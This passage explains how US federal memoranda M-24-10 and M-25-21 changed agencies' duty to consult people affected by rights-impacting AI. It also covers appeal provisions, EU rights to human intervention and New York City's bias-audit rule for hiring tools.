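American federal agencies briefly had a stronger duty to consult than they do now. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which covered AI that affects people's rights or safety. For systems affecting rights, agencies had to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, and use what they learned in their decisions about the system. Memorandum M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025. Agencies must now seek feedback from "end users and the public" where appropriate. The end user of a benefits model is often the caseworker, so an agency could consult its own staff and invite general comments from the public without speaking to any applicants.

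Both memoranda provide for human review and appeals, which the job seekers Wang and colleagues studied valued highly. But neither gives affected people the power to stop a system, and neither binds counties, state courts or private employers.

Wang and colleagues describe some local and European rules that protect applicants more directly. The EU's data protection law gives people a qualified right to have a human intervene in certain fully automated decisions and to contest the result. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to commission a bias audit and to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but it does not require employers to provide one.
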